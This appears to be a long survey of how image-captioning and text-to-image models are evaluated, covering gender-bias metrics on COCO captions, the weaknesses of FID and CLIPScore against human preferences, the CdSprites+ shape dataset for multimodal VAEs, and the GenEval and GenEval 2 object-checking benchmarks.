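Equalizer is a training method that makes a model base gender words on the person instead of the surroundings. It reduced gender errors but raised LIC by 4.6 points. Hirota and colleagues suggest that, once the model has predicted a gender, it adds words associated with that gender even if the things they name aren't in the picture.

Human captions are a doubtful baseline because they score about 39, well above the no-clue level of 25. A LIC of zero would therefore mean only that a model's captions reveal gender as much as human captions do. OSCAR scores 23.5 points above the no-clue level, but its LIC is only 9.2 because LIC measures the difference from human captions.

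A score of 39 could reflect the choice of photographs rather than prejudice among the describers. If the men in COCO more often hold baseball bats, "a person swinging a bat" is an accurate caption and also a good clue that the person is a man. Using equal numbers of men and women doesn't change what they are doing in the photographs. The baseline combines the effects of picture choice and word choice, which Zhao and colleagues' matched pairs were meant to separate.

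LIC also alters the human captions before scoring them. People use more varied words than models do, so the method replaces any word the model never uses with the same "unknown" marker. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) point out in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can then become identical. When they instead substituted the closest word the model does use, such as "wheel" for "tire", the human score rose by 4% to 6% on average. A similar rise in the table above would lower each LIC by roughly two points, which is more than half of NIC's total.

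LIC scores also depend on the choice of classifier. When Hirota and colleagues switched to one built on the language model BERT, NIC's LIC fell from 3.7 to −0.8, though NIC still had the lowest value and NIC+Equalizer the highest. LIC seems better at finding extreme models than at showing whether a particular model amplifies bias.

Nair and colleagues propose a measure that tests separately whether a person's gender leads a model to mention certain objects and whether objects lead it to assign a certain gender. Compared with COCO's human captions, all 13 models they tested had less bias from gender to objects, but eight had more from objects to gender. Three of the 13 had not been trained on COCO, so their figures show differences from its captions, not amplification. The measure also assumes that the object is the only informative part of the sentence. Even so, the results suggest that "all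 models amplify gender bias" oversimplifies what LIC found.

### Whose ordinary description?

A defender of these datasets could reply that a benchmark of human description should reflect how people ordinarily describe things. Van Miltenburg partly agrees, warning that removing bias from descriptions could make them less representative.

The reply holds if the aim is to predict what people will write or to understand what they mean. A program trying to find the "baseball player" that somebody mentioned does better if it has learned that the phrase usually refers to a man. CIDEr also needs typical captions, including their omissions, because it is meant to measure how close a caption is to a typical one.

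This argument doesn't hold for testing whether a caption is accurate, because the nurse guess would earn marks for being common. It is also weak for captions that serve blind readers. A sighted reader can look at the image and doubt that the bald man is the woman's boss, but a blind reader may have only the caption. Leaving out every mention of race wouldn't be right for these readers either, because blind people in studies cited by Zhao and colleagues wanted such descriptions in certain contexts.

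What counts as "ordinary" also depends on who is describing the image. *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) compared English and Hindi captions of the same images and found that captions shared fewer keywords across the two languages than within one. Many words in the English captions had no counterpart in the Hindi ones. A model that described images as Hindi speakers do could therefore score lower against English references, even if its captions were translated perfectly.

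Zhao and colleagues recommend removing slurs from the captions and giving caption writers clearer instructions, such as not to label gender or race. Such instructions would make the reference captions better for testing accuracy, but worse as a record of how people ordinarily describe each other.

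## COCO captions as prompts for text-to-image models

COCO's workers wrote captions for existing photographs. A text-to-image model gets only the caption and has to generate an image that fits it. That image can match the caption perfectly and still look nothing like the original photograph, so it isn't obvious what use the photograph has in evaluating the model.

Researchers began using COCO captions as prompts early. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper on the first DALL-E, reports a test on 30,000 captions from COCO's validation set. The test was "zero-shot", meaning the model had not trained on COCO's captions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on DALL-E 2, describes FID on COCO as standard practice and reports a record zero-shot FID of 10.39.

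### Two scores from 30,000 captions

To calculate FID, the researcher brings the generated images and the real photographs to the same small size, usually 256 by 256 pixels. Inception V3 then turns every image into 2,048 numbers, called features. For each set of images, a program calculates the average of every feature (the mean, μ) and a table of how much the features vary, separately and together (the covariance matrix, Σ). With r for the real set and g for the generated one, the score is:

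FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr stands for the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The formula is much simpler with a single feature. Each covariance matrix is then just the square of a standard deviation s, and the second part becomes s_r² + s_g² − 2s_r s_g, which is (s_r − s_g)². If m is the mean, this leaves:

FID = (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)²

Suppose the feature measures how cluttered a picture is, and COCO's photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model whose images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an FID of 1 + 1 = 2. Another model has the correct mean of 5, but all its images are equally cluttered, so its standard deviation is 0 and its FID is 0 + 4 = 4. FID therefore penalizes a lack of variety as well as a wrong average.

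Researchers usually report CLIPScore alongside FID, a pairing that *X&Fuse* (2023) also describes as standard practice. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score for grading captions. CLIP turns the text into one list of numbers, c, and the image into another, v. The score depends on the angle between them:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives a CLIPScore of 0.75. A model's score is the average over all its images.

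CLIPScore responds to meaning. Hessel and colleagues tested it on COCO captions with one object swapped for another, such as a motorcycle for a bicycle, and it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. But that test compared different captions for the same image, so it doesn't directly show how well CLIPScore compares different images generated from the same caption. Papers also use different versions of CLIP, so their scores are often not comparable. For example, *SD3.5-Flash* (2025) uses the same small version as Hessel and colleagues, while *SDXL* (2023) uses a larger one.

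### What a caption leaves open

One COCO caption is "there is a woman that is cutting a white cake". It doesn't mention the woman's age or clothes, the room, the size of the cake, or what she is cutting it with. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) uses a similar example, "a monkey cutting a cake", which implies a cutting tool without naming one. The paper points out that any description of reasonable length has to omit most of what a picture shows. Some omitted details are defaults that nobody thinks to mention, such as people wearing clothes. Others depend on where the reader lives, such as what people eat for breakfast or which side of a car has the steering wheel. Captions also rarely specify the camera angle, the lighting, or whether the picture should be a photograph, a cartoon or a woodcut.

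A picture usually has to be specific on most of these points. Suppose the COCO photograph shows a bride in a marquee with a long steel knife, and a model draws an elderly woman in a kitchen with a plastic one. Both pictures match the caption, but a program that compared them detail by detail would mark the model down for many choices that the caption left open. The work on missing matches found that a caption fits several photographs on average, even within COCO's own test set.

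COCO's instructions asked annotators to describe only the important parts of the scene, so omitting other details is not an error. The problem is treating the caption as a specification and the photograph as the only image that satisfies it.

The usual scores, CLIPScore and FID, don't require each generated image to resemble the photograph its caption describes. CLIPScore doesn't use the photograph, and FID compares whole sets of images. However, FID still treats COCO's mix of details that captions leave out as the correct one. COCO shows about two men for every woman, so a model that drew equal numbers of men and women for captions that mention only "a person" would produce images further from the reference set, to the extent that Inception's features capture the difference. A watercolour of a woman cutting a white cake fits the caption, but a set of 30,000 watercolours would have a very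 poor FID. Hutchinson and colleagues suspect that one earlier paper treated photorealism as the goal partly because its model was trained and tested on COCO's photographs.

They suggest that a model given an underspecified prompt would do better to produce several images covering the different interpretations, or to keep the picture as vague as the text, for instance by drawing a stick figure for "a boss". The usual COCO test doesn't measure either ability. It uses one image per caption, so it can't show whether a model would vary the woman, the knife or the kitchen across ten more images.

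### FID against human judges

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) checked the standard test against human preferences. They built a website where visitors typed a prompt, saw two generated images and chose the one they preferred. They then trained a version of CLIP on more than half a million of these choices to predict which image a user would pick. Its score for an image, called PickScore, depends on the prompt and needs no reference photograph.

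To compare PickScore with FID, Kirstain and colleagues drew 100 random captions from COCO's validation set and generated an image for each with nine models. Human judges ranked the nine images for each caption, with ties allowed, and these rankings gave each model a win rate. Kirstain and colleagues then recalculated the win rates using PickScore, and again using FID, counting the model with the lower COCO FID as the winner every time. The human win rates had a correlation of 0.917 with PickScore's and −0.900 with FID's, which means FID ranked the models almost in reverse.

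A score that ignores the prompts should have had a correlation with human preferences near zero, not a strongly negative one. Kirstain and colleagues suspect the cause is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. High guidance produces vivid images, which people tend to like but which look less like COCO's photographs. In the one-feature example above, raising the mean from 5 to 7 adds 4 to a model's FID, regardless of how much people like the images.

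The nine models were three programs (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0), each run at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. The result is good evidence that FID gives worse scores to a setting people like, but it doesn't show that FID would reverse the order of nine unrelated systems. PickScore had an advantage, because its training data included images from two of the three programs at various guidance scales. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers, though it is hard to see how that could have produced a correlation of −0.900.

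PickScore and FID scored images generated from the same captions. If the captions had been too vague or subjective for a program to use, PickScore should have failed too. The failure was therefore largely due to FID and its use of COCO's photographs as the reference. Rewriting the captions would not have helped, because FID does not take them as input.

This doesn't fully answer Sejnova and colleagues' question of whether a program can judge meaning, because the people in this study ranked images by preference, which mixes accuracy with beauty. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than ordinary CLIP did, sometimes ones that were less faithful to the prompt. A score can therefore match people's preferences among pictures of a woman and a cake but fail to detect that the cake is brown.

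CLIPScore also agrees only modestly with human preferences. Kirstain and colleagues compared several scores with about 14,000 choices that users made on their own prompts, with images from 45 combinations of model and guidance scale. PickScore had a correlation of 0.790 with the users' ranking of the models, and CLIP only 0.313. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP picked the image paid annotators preferred 65.1% of the time. Two people agreed 78.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

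### What goes wrong inside FID

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, trace FID's errors to three features of its design.

Inception V3 was trained on about a million images, each with one prominent object from a list of 1,000 classes. Its features may not capture much of what a modern image generator can draw, such as several objects in an unusual arrangement.

The formula is also exact only if the features follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose half of COCO's photographs had a clutter value of 3 and the other half a value of 7. Their mean would be 5 and their standard deviation 2. A model whose images followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a perfect FID of 0, even though about two thirds of its images would lie between 3 and 7, where COCO has no photographs. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard statistical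 tests on the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three firmly rejected a normal distribution.

The covariance matrix used in FID has 2,048 rows and columns, so estimating its more than four million entries takes many images. For Stable Diffusion, Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID became reliable only above about 20,000 images. With fewer images, the score is biased by different amounts for different models, so changing the sample size can change their ranking.

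They then tested whether FID detects damage to images. Muse, a text-to-image model, stores each image as a grid of coded patches. The researchers gave each patch in Muse's images a 20% chance of being replaced with a random one. The images looked worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. The captions, the model and the reference photographs were unchanged, so only the score can be at fault. FID also improved at first when they damaged COCO's own photographs in this way and compared them with the originals, a test that used no captions.

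Human ratings also contradicted FID for Muse. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full model with a version they had stopped early to make its images worse. Three people judged each pair of images, generated from 1,633 PartiPrompts prompts, without knowing which model had made which. The majority preferred the full model in 92.5% of the pairs and the early-stopped version in 6.9%. On COCO, the early-stopped version had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. The ratings and FID scores were based on different prompts, and the study covers only one model, so it shows that FID can be badly wrong but not how often.

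An appendix to *SDXL*, the paper that introduced a later version of Stable Diffusion, reports FID on 10,000 COCO pairs for SDXL and two earlier versions. SDXL had the worst FID of the three but a slightly better CLIP score. *SDXL* cites this as support for Kirstain and colleagues' finding and argues that people should judge such models. The sample was only half the size that Jayasumana and colleagues consider necessary, which weakens the result a little.

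### Does FID do better with other prompts?

FID appears at first to work better when the prompts don't come from COCO, as it should if COCO's captions were the main problem. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares FID and other scores with human preferences on three sets of prompts, including the HPDv2 test set from Wu and colleagues.

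| | HPDv2 | PartiPrompts | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| What the scores had to rank | nine models and real photographs | four models | nine models |
| Reference images for FID | the image people liked best for each prompt | the image people liked best for each prompt | COCO photographs |
| Source of the human ranking | votes on these images | votes on these images | a public leaderboard |
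| FID: squared correlation with people | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| FID: pairs ranked as people ranked them | 86.7% | 100% | 41.7% |
| CLIPScore: pairs ranked as people ranked them | 15.6% | 50% | 47.2% |

The FID figures agree with the model scores in the published tables. The CLIPScore and FID percentages on PartiPrompts follow from the published rankings of its four models, which make only six pairs. The HPDv2 table has one apparent error. It lists GLIDE as people's favourite model, but Wu and colleagues' own benchmark ranks GLIDE last of twenty. If Koo and colleagues only mixed up the row names, the correlations still hold.

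The unsquared correlation between FID and people's ratings on COCO is about +0.29, so the models that people preferred had slightly worse FIDs. This weak tendency comes from a single model, the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and without it the correlation is almost exactly zero. FID was therefore uninformative on these nine models, which is bad for a benchmark but much less extreme than the near-perfect reversal in Pick-a-Pic.

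FID's good results on the other two sets are less impressive than they look because of how the reference images were chosen. Koo and colleagues used the image that people liked best for each prompt, so the references came from the same images that FID was used to score. If people liked one model's image best for 40% of the prompts, that model would supply 40% of the reference set, and its FID would be low almost automatically. This did not happen on COCO, where the references were photographs.

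The comparison can't show that COCO's captions caused the low figure, because the sets differ in more than their prompts. HPDv2 includes some much weaker models (win rates range from 9% to 81%), and large gaps between models are easier to detect. A quarter of HPDv2's prompts are also COCO captions, and all three sets are far smaller than the 20,000 images that FID needs.

Another score in the same table suggests that they didn't. HPS v2, which Wu and colleagues trained on human choices, used images generated from COCO captions and ordered 80.6% of the pairs of models the same way as the human ranking, even though that ranking came from a leaderboard where people vote on images for other prompts. As in Pick-a-Pic, the models' images for COCO captions differed enough for a learned score to tell the models apart.

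Koo and colleagues' cFreD changes the formula to compare generated and reference images given their prompts. On COCO, cFreD ranked 66.7% of the pairs correctly, better than FID but well below HPS v2. This result may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because they chose its two networks after trying 43 image models with 43 text models. In the supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, the correlations for these combinations on COCO range from about 0 to 0.30, far lower than on HPDv2. The version published in 2026, *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Frechet Distance*, also applies the score to video.

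Other attempts to improve on FID have not worked consistently across test sets. Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which uses CLIP's features and doesn't assume a normal distribution. It ranked Muse's versions correctly and did well on HPDv2 (80%), but did worse than FID on Koo and colleagues' COCO test. A weighted sum of FID and CLIPScore, tuned on COCO, got 60% of the pairs right on that test but only 30% on HPDv2. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (2025) concludes more generally that results for a model or a metric from one set of prompts or one group of judges don't reliably carry over to others.

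### What users ask for

Kirstain and colleagues also object to the captions themselves, and this objection would hold even if the scoring were perfect. COCO's captions describe amateur photographs of everyday scenes, such as "Two men that are standing in a kitchen." People who use image generators mostly want pictures of things that couldn't be photographed. Prompts from the Pick-a-Pic website include "Giant ice cream cone melting and creating a river through a city" and a portrait of a fluffy ninja teddy bear. A model could be excellent at everyday scenes and poor at imaginary ones, and you couldn't tell from its COCO score. Kirstain and colleagues recommend testing on users' prompts instead of COCO's captions, or at least alongside them.

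This is a fair criticism of COCO as a measure of how well a model serves its users. But users' prompts can be worse than COCO captions for testing whether an image matches the meaning of its prompt. Kirstain and colleagues list a prompt that asks for a portrait of Darth Vader that is "insanely detailed", "extremely intricate" and "award winning". A program can check whether a picture shows two men in a kitchen, but there is no way to check from a picture whether it has won an award. These phrases are more subjective than the "piercing eyes" that Sejnova and colleagues object to in captions.

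Wu and colleagues found problems with the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection that people had typed into an image generator. About 15% of the prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation. A model trained without those names can't respond to them, even if it generates good images. Some prompts are also contradictory, such as a request for a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. They agreed that captions of real images may not reflect what users want, but they still used COCO captions for the photographic part of their benchmark.

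### FID on COCO in 2026

Papers still report FID on COCO, including some that question the metric. *Paragraph-to-Image Generation with Information-Enriched Diffusion Model* (2023) gives an FID of 9.64 and argues in the same paragraph that FID may be the wrong way to measure image quality. Several of the 2026 papers mentioned earlier also report FID on COCO, as does *CoRe* (November 2026).

*CoRe* presents FID as a comparison between sets of images. Resolution, the preparation of the photographs and the guidance setting all affect the result, so the table records how each team obtained its figure. It leaves out figures from teams that generated several images per caption and kept the best, such as OFA-L's 10.5, for which CLIP chose from 24 images. *CoRe* also reports its own FID of 27.35 for the released MiniT2I-B/16 model, and notes that the model's published FID comes from an earlier stage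 of training than the version people can download.

Used this way, FID measures only how closely generated images resemble ordinary photographs. *CoRe* trained its models further on synthetic images, and their FID rose to between 28 and 33 on COCO and to between 13 and 16 on CC12M, the larger successor to Conceptual Captions. The models' images had become less like the photographs in either dataset, but FID doesn't measure whether they followed the prompts better or worse than before.

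The other main use is to check how much quality a model has lost in distillation. *SD3.5-Flash* compares several fast models on 30,000 COCO captions. Its own model had a worse FID than rivals distilled from SDXL, but was competitive on the other scores. It beat its teacher on some of them, including GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the images against the prompts. The paper attributes the worse FID to the teacher, since other fast models with the same teacher also did badly on average.

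FID rankings can contradict people's preferences even when comparing a model with a faster version of itself, where the captions, the photographs and often the style stay the same. When Jayasumana and colleagues compared Muse with a version that used fewer steps, people rejected the version with the better FID in more than nine pairs out of ten.

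## Tests built so that a program can mark them: CdSprites+ and GenEval

COCO's photographs and captions came first, and researchers then had to find ways to score models on them. A benchmark can instead be built around what a program can check. Sejnova and colleagues did this for multimodal VAEs with CdSprites+, a dataset of simple shapes. GenEval does something similar for text-to-image models, using short prompts about everyday objects.

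### Shapes with captions in a fixed order

A CdSprites+ image is 64 pixels square and contains a single shape. A program draws the image and writes the caption from the same list of features. The dataset has five levels of difficulty, and each adds one feature to both the image and the caption.

| Level | Added feature | Possible combinations | Example caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shape (heart, square or ellipse) | 3 | square |
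| 2 | size (small or big) | 6 | small square |
| 3 | colour (five options) | 30 | small red square |
| 4 | position (four quarters of the image) | 120 | small red square at top left |
| 5 | background (dark or light) | 240 | small red square at top left on dark |

The words always come in this order, but Sejnova and colleagues made the models spell them letter by letter so that the text would be harder to learn. The program also rotates and shifts each shape and adds texture to the colours. The captions don't describe these changes, and a model can't succeed by memorizing 240 pictures. The dataset grows from 75,000 pairs at Level 1 to 960,000 at Level 5.

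To mark a caption, the program splits it into words and looks each one up by its position. At Level 5, for instance, the first word has to be a size and the second a colour. The program then checks whether the words match the image the model was describing. To mark an image, it runs a set of classifiers, small networks each trained in advance to recognize one feature, and compares their outputs with the caption the model received.

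The Strict score is the percentage of outputs with no mistakes. The Features score is the average number of correct features. If the image is a small red square at top left on a dark background and the model writes "small red heart at top left on dark", the caption fails on Strict but gets four out of five on Features. A misspelt "sqaare" also fails on Strict. A third score, Letters, is the share of correct letters.

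These choices deal with each of the four complaints about COCO:

- **Noise:** the program makes no typos and has only one word for each feature, so a correct caption can't lose marks for a synonym.
- **Subjectivity:** all captions at a given level mention the same features, so nobody has to decide what is important. "Big" and "small" refer to two fixed sizes.
- **Bias:** the program combines the features itself, so red doesn't have to go with hearts the way cake goes with children at tables in COCO.
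- **Common sense:** everything in the caption is visible in the image.

CdSprites+ also avoids COCO's problem of missing answers. Each image has exactly one correct caption, and the program accepts any image that has the features in the caption, whatever its other features. Every image that fits "small red square" therefore counts as correct. This works only because the program has a complete list of the features that the caption specifies.

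Marking images is less reliable than marking text because the classifiers can be wrong. An ordinary classifier also has to output one of its labels even when the image is a blur, so a model that draws nothing recognizable will still get some features right by chance.

### How the four models combine images and text

Sejnova and colleagues tested four multimodal VAEs that differ mainly in how they combine an image with its caption. Each encoder produces a bell curve of likely values, with mean m and variance v, for every number in the shared list. Each image-caption pair therefore gives two curves per number, one from the image and one from the text.

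**MVAE** multiplies the curves, a method called a product of experts. The result is another bell curve:

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

m = v × (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂)

Suppose the image gives a mean of 2 with a variance of 1, and the text gives a mean of 4 with a variance of 1/3. The combined variance is 1/4 and the combined mean is 3.5. The text counts for more because its curve is narrower, and the combined curve is narrower than either.

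**MMVAE** averages the curves instead, which makes a mixture of experts. In the same example, half the values would come from the curve around 2 and half from the curve around 4. Neither input makes the other's estimate more precise.

**MoPoE** forms a product for every possible subset of the inputs and then mixes the results. An image and a caption have three subsets (image only, text only and both), but five kinds of data would have 31, so the method requires much more computation as kinds of data are added.

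**DMVAE** splits the list into shared numbers, for what the image and text have in common, and private numbers, for what is specific to each. A shape's colour belongs in the shared numbers, and its exact angle, which no caption mentions, in the image's private numbers.

### Where the models fall to chance

Writing captions separated the models well up to Level 3. The table gives the percentage of captions that were completely correct.

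| Level | MVAE | MMVAE | MoPoE | DMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 64 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 55 | 41 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 59 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Level 3, MVAE captioned 59% of the images correctly and MMVAE only 2%. These figures are for each model's best list length, but MVAE also led at the other lengths, scoring 22% and 45% while MMVAE never exceeded 2%. Sejnova and colleagues note that an earlier study had found products better than mixtures when the inputs have to be combined, as they do here. MVAE's lead on Level 2 is much less certain, because its score had a standard deviation of 27 points across training runs.

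A program that captioned every Level 1 image "square" would be right about a third of the time. MoPoE and DMVAE did worse and got only about a quarter of the letters right, so misspelling explains much of their low scores.

All four models did badly at drawing images from captions. Sejnova and colleagues don't give a chance level, so the one below is 1 divided by the number of combinations.

| Level | Chance | MVAE | MMVAE | MoPoE | DMVAE |
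|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 52 | 47 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16 | 18 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only MVAE and MMVAE scored clearly above chance on Level 1, where the task is to draw one of three shapes, and no model did on Level 2. The scores on Level 3 are slightly above chance but within a few points of each other, and by Level 5 the test can't distinguish between the models.

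The Features scores lead to the same conclusion. Random guessing at Level 5 would get 1.78 out of 5 features right on average (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2), and all four models scored 1.8.

The chance figures assume that every combination is equally common, but big and small shapes may not be. Sejnova and colleagues give the ratio of small to big objects as 1:5, which could describe either their sizes or their numbers. If big shapes are five times as common, a model could score 28% on Level 2 by always drawing a big heart, which is more than any of the four models scored.

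Sejnova and colleagues consider the decline from level to level desirable, because only a challenging benchmark can distinguish between models. The benchmark does this for captions on the first three levels, but for images these VAEs needed something easier than Level 2. The marking was reliable enough to reveal this, whereas FID on COCO would not have been.

### Why not birds or faces?

VAE researchers already had captioned photographs that were simpler than COCO's, but images generated from those captions were hard to mark too. CelebA's labels for celebrity portraits include "attractive" and "young", which are matters of opinion, and the portraits that VAEs generate are usually too blurry to check for details such as lipstick. For the bird photographs in CUB, researchers had stopped generating pixels. Their models produced a numerical summary of an image, and a program looked up the real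 photograph with the closest summary, so the output was always a photograph already in the collection.

Outputs on digit datasets are easy to mark, but these datasets have only ten categories and one level of difficulty. On MNIST-SVHN, which pairs handwritten digits with photographed house numbers, the four VAEs produced a matching digit 81% to 95% of the time. The same models could hardly draw a heart on request in CdSprites+, so their success on digits was not good evidence of a more general ability.

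Sejnova and colleagues acknowledge that CdSprites+ is much simpler than real-world data. A good score on its shapes wouldn't show that a model could handle two overlapping objects, or a more complex scene such as a kitchen. The dataset doesn't appear to have become a standard test, since the 2026 papers on multimodal VAEs mentioned earlier use other data.

### GenEval: checking images with an object detector

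Text-to-image models can draw far more than hearts and squares, so a test for them needs more varied prompts. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) also fills in templates, but with the names of COCO's 80 kinds of object. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks. The last two columns give the 2023 scores of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and IF-XL, the best model tested.

| Task | Prompts | Example | SDXL | IF-XL |
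|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a bench and a dog | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three dogs | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a blue cow | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog left of a bench | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Two coloured objects | 100 | a photo of a red dog and a blue bench | 0.23 | 0.35 |

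The model generates four images for each prompt, and a program checks each image in up to four steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects and outlines them.
2. For counting prompts, the program compares the number of objects with the number in the prompt. It accepts only detections with at least 90% confidence here, because the detector otherwise finds too many.
3. For position prompts, it compares the centres of the two objects. They have to be a minimum distance apart to count as left, right, above or below.
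4. For colour prompts, it crops the image to the object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP pick the closest colour name.

An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The program averages the results within each task, then averages the six task scores, which gives IF-XL an overall score of 0.61.

The prompts don't come from photographs, so there is no reference image to match, and they can describe unlikely objects such as a blue cow. When an image fails, the program also reports why. Ghosh and colleagues used these reports to find that IF-XL tends to put the first object in the prompt on the left and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 often swaps the colours of two objects, errors that an FID or a CLIPScore can't reveal.

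Ghosh and colleagues compared GenEval with people's judgments of 1,200 images, a third of them real photographs from the web. GenEval's results matched a person's judgment 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two people. CLIPScore reached 80%, even though the researchers had tuned its pass mark separately for each task. GenEval's lead over CLIPScore was largest for counting, at 22 points.

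GenEval still depends on COCO, though not on its captions, because its object detector was trained on COCO's labelled photographs. Ghosh and colleagues found that the detector performed poorly on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind. It also can't count fingers, because COCO has labels for people but not for their fingers.

### GenEval's growing disagreement with people

By 2025, GenEval was a standard test, and papers often reported improvements of two or three points on it. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval's judgments still agreed with people's. They generated an image for every prompt with eight models released between 2022 and 2025, and three people judged whether each image matched its prompt.

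The last column of the table is a calculation that isn't in the paper. It shows the score each model would get if GenEval wrongly failed 13% of good images and wrongly passed 13% of bad ones, whatever model made them.

| Model | GenEval | People | With constant 13% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 68.6 |
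| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| Bagel (with reasoning) | 78.8 | 87.7 | 77.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 81.9 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of people's judgments for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this growing disagreement benchmark drift. They argue that it happens because images from newer models are less like what the detector and CLIP learned to recognize.

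The last column suggests that this is only part of the explanation. GenEval passes some bad images and fails some good ones, and these errors roughly cancel out when a model gets about half its images right. A model that gets nearly everything right produces few bad images that could pass by mistake, so almost all the errors lower its score. A constant error rate predicts GenEval's actual score to within 1.5 points for six of the eight models. FLUX.1-dev and Gemini scored about four and six points lower than predicted, and the detector may well be less accurate on their images.

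GenEval may also not have agreed closely with people at the start. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, people gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 0.57 and IF-XL, the best model of 2023, a score of 0.72. GenEval's scores were 0.50 and 0.61, so it was already 11 points too low for IF-XL. The two groups of raters also differed from each other by more than 14 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1, though they answered different questions about different images.

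Whatever the cause, GenEval now ranks good models incorrectly. People rank Gemini first, but GenEval puts it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. A constant error rate could not reverse the order, so the program must be making more mistakes on Gemini's images than on the other two models'.

Most of the test has also become too easy. Developers often have a language model add detail to a prompt before the image model receives it. With prompts rewritten this way, people scored the four newest models between 94.8% and 96.7%. These scores differ by at most about two points, and GenEval's own errors are several times larger than that.

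*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for generating images, reports a similar result from a smaller check. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. This is weaker evidence than the human study because the second judge is also a model and the images come from one system.

Researchers still use GenEval with its original detector, as *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) does. Some also train models on prompts in GenEval's format. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) made sure that none of its training prompts were among the 553 test prompts, but a model can still learn the templates, so the paper also reports results on GenEval 2.

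### Longer prompts in GenEval 2

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, also made from templates. They combine 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, with colours, materials, patterns, numbers up to seven, and actions such as chasing. Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of "atoms", the separate things that have to be right in the image. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. There are 100 prompts at each length from three to ten atoms.

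Qwen-Image did best when people did the marking. With rewritten prompts, it got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. If a model had an independent 85.3% chance of getting each atom right, it would complete 62% of the three-atom prompts and 20% of the ten-atom prompts, and its average over the whole test would be 38%, close to the actual 35.8%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from having to get many things right at once, as with the Strict score in CdSprites+.

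Scores also vary between skills. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions only 60% of the time. People can readily check an object's position, unlike "award winning" or "piercing eyes". In a pilot study by Kamath and colleagues, three people marked 200 images, and all three agreed on 91% of the marks.

### Asking questions about an image

An object detector recognizes only the categories it has learned. A model that answers questions about images can check almost anything a prompt might mention. Visual question answering (VQA) models are the basis of several scores, including these three:

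- **VQAScore** asks a single question, such as "Does this image show three pink pigs?", and uses the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".
- **TIFA** has a language model break the prompt into several questions with known answers. The score is the share that the VQA model answers correctly.
- **Soft-TIFA**, the score Kamath and colleagues designed for GenEval 2, asks one question for each atom and averages the probabilities of the right answers.

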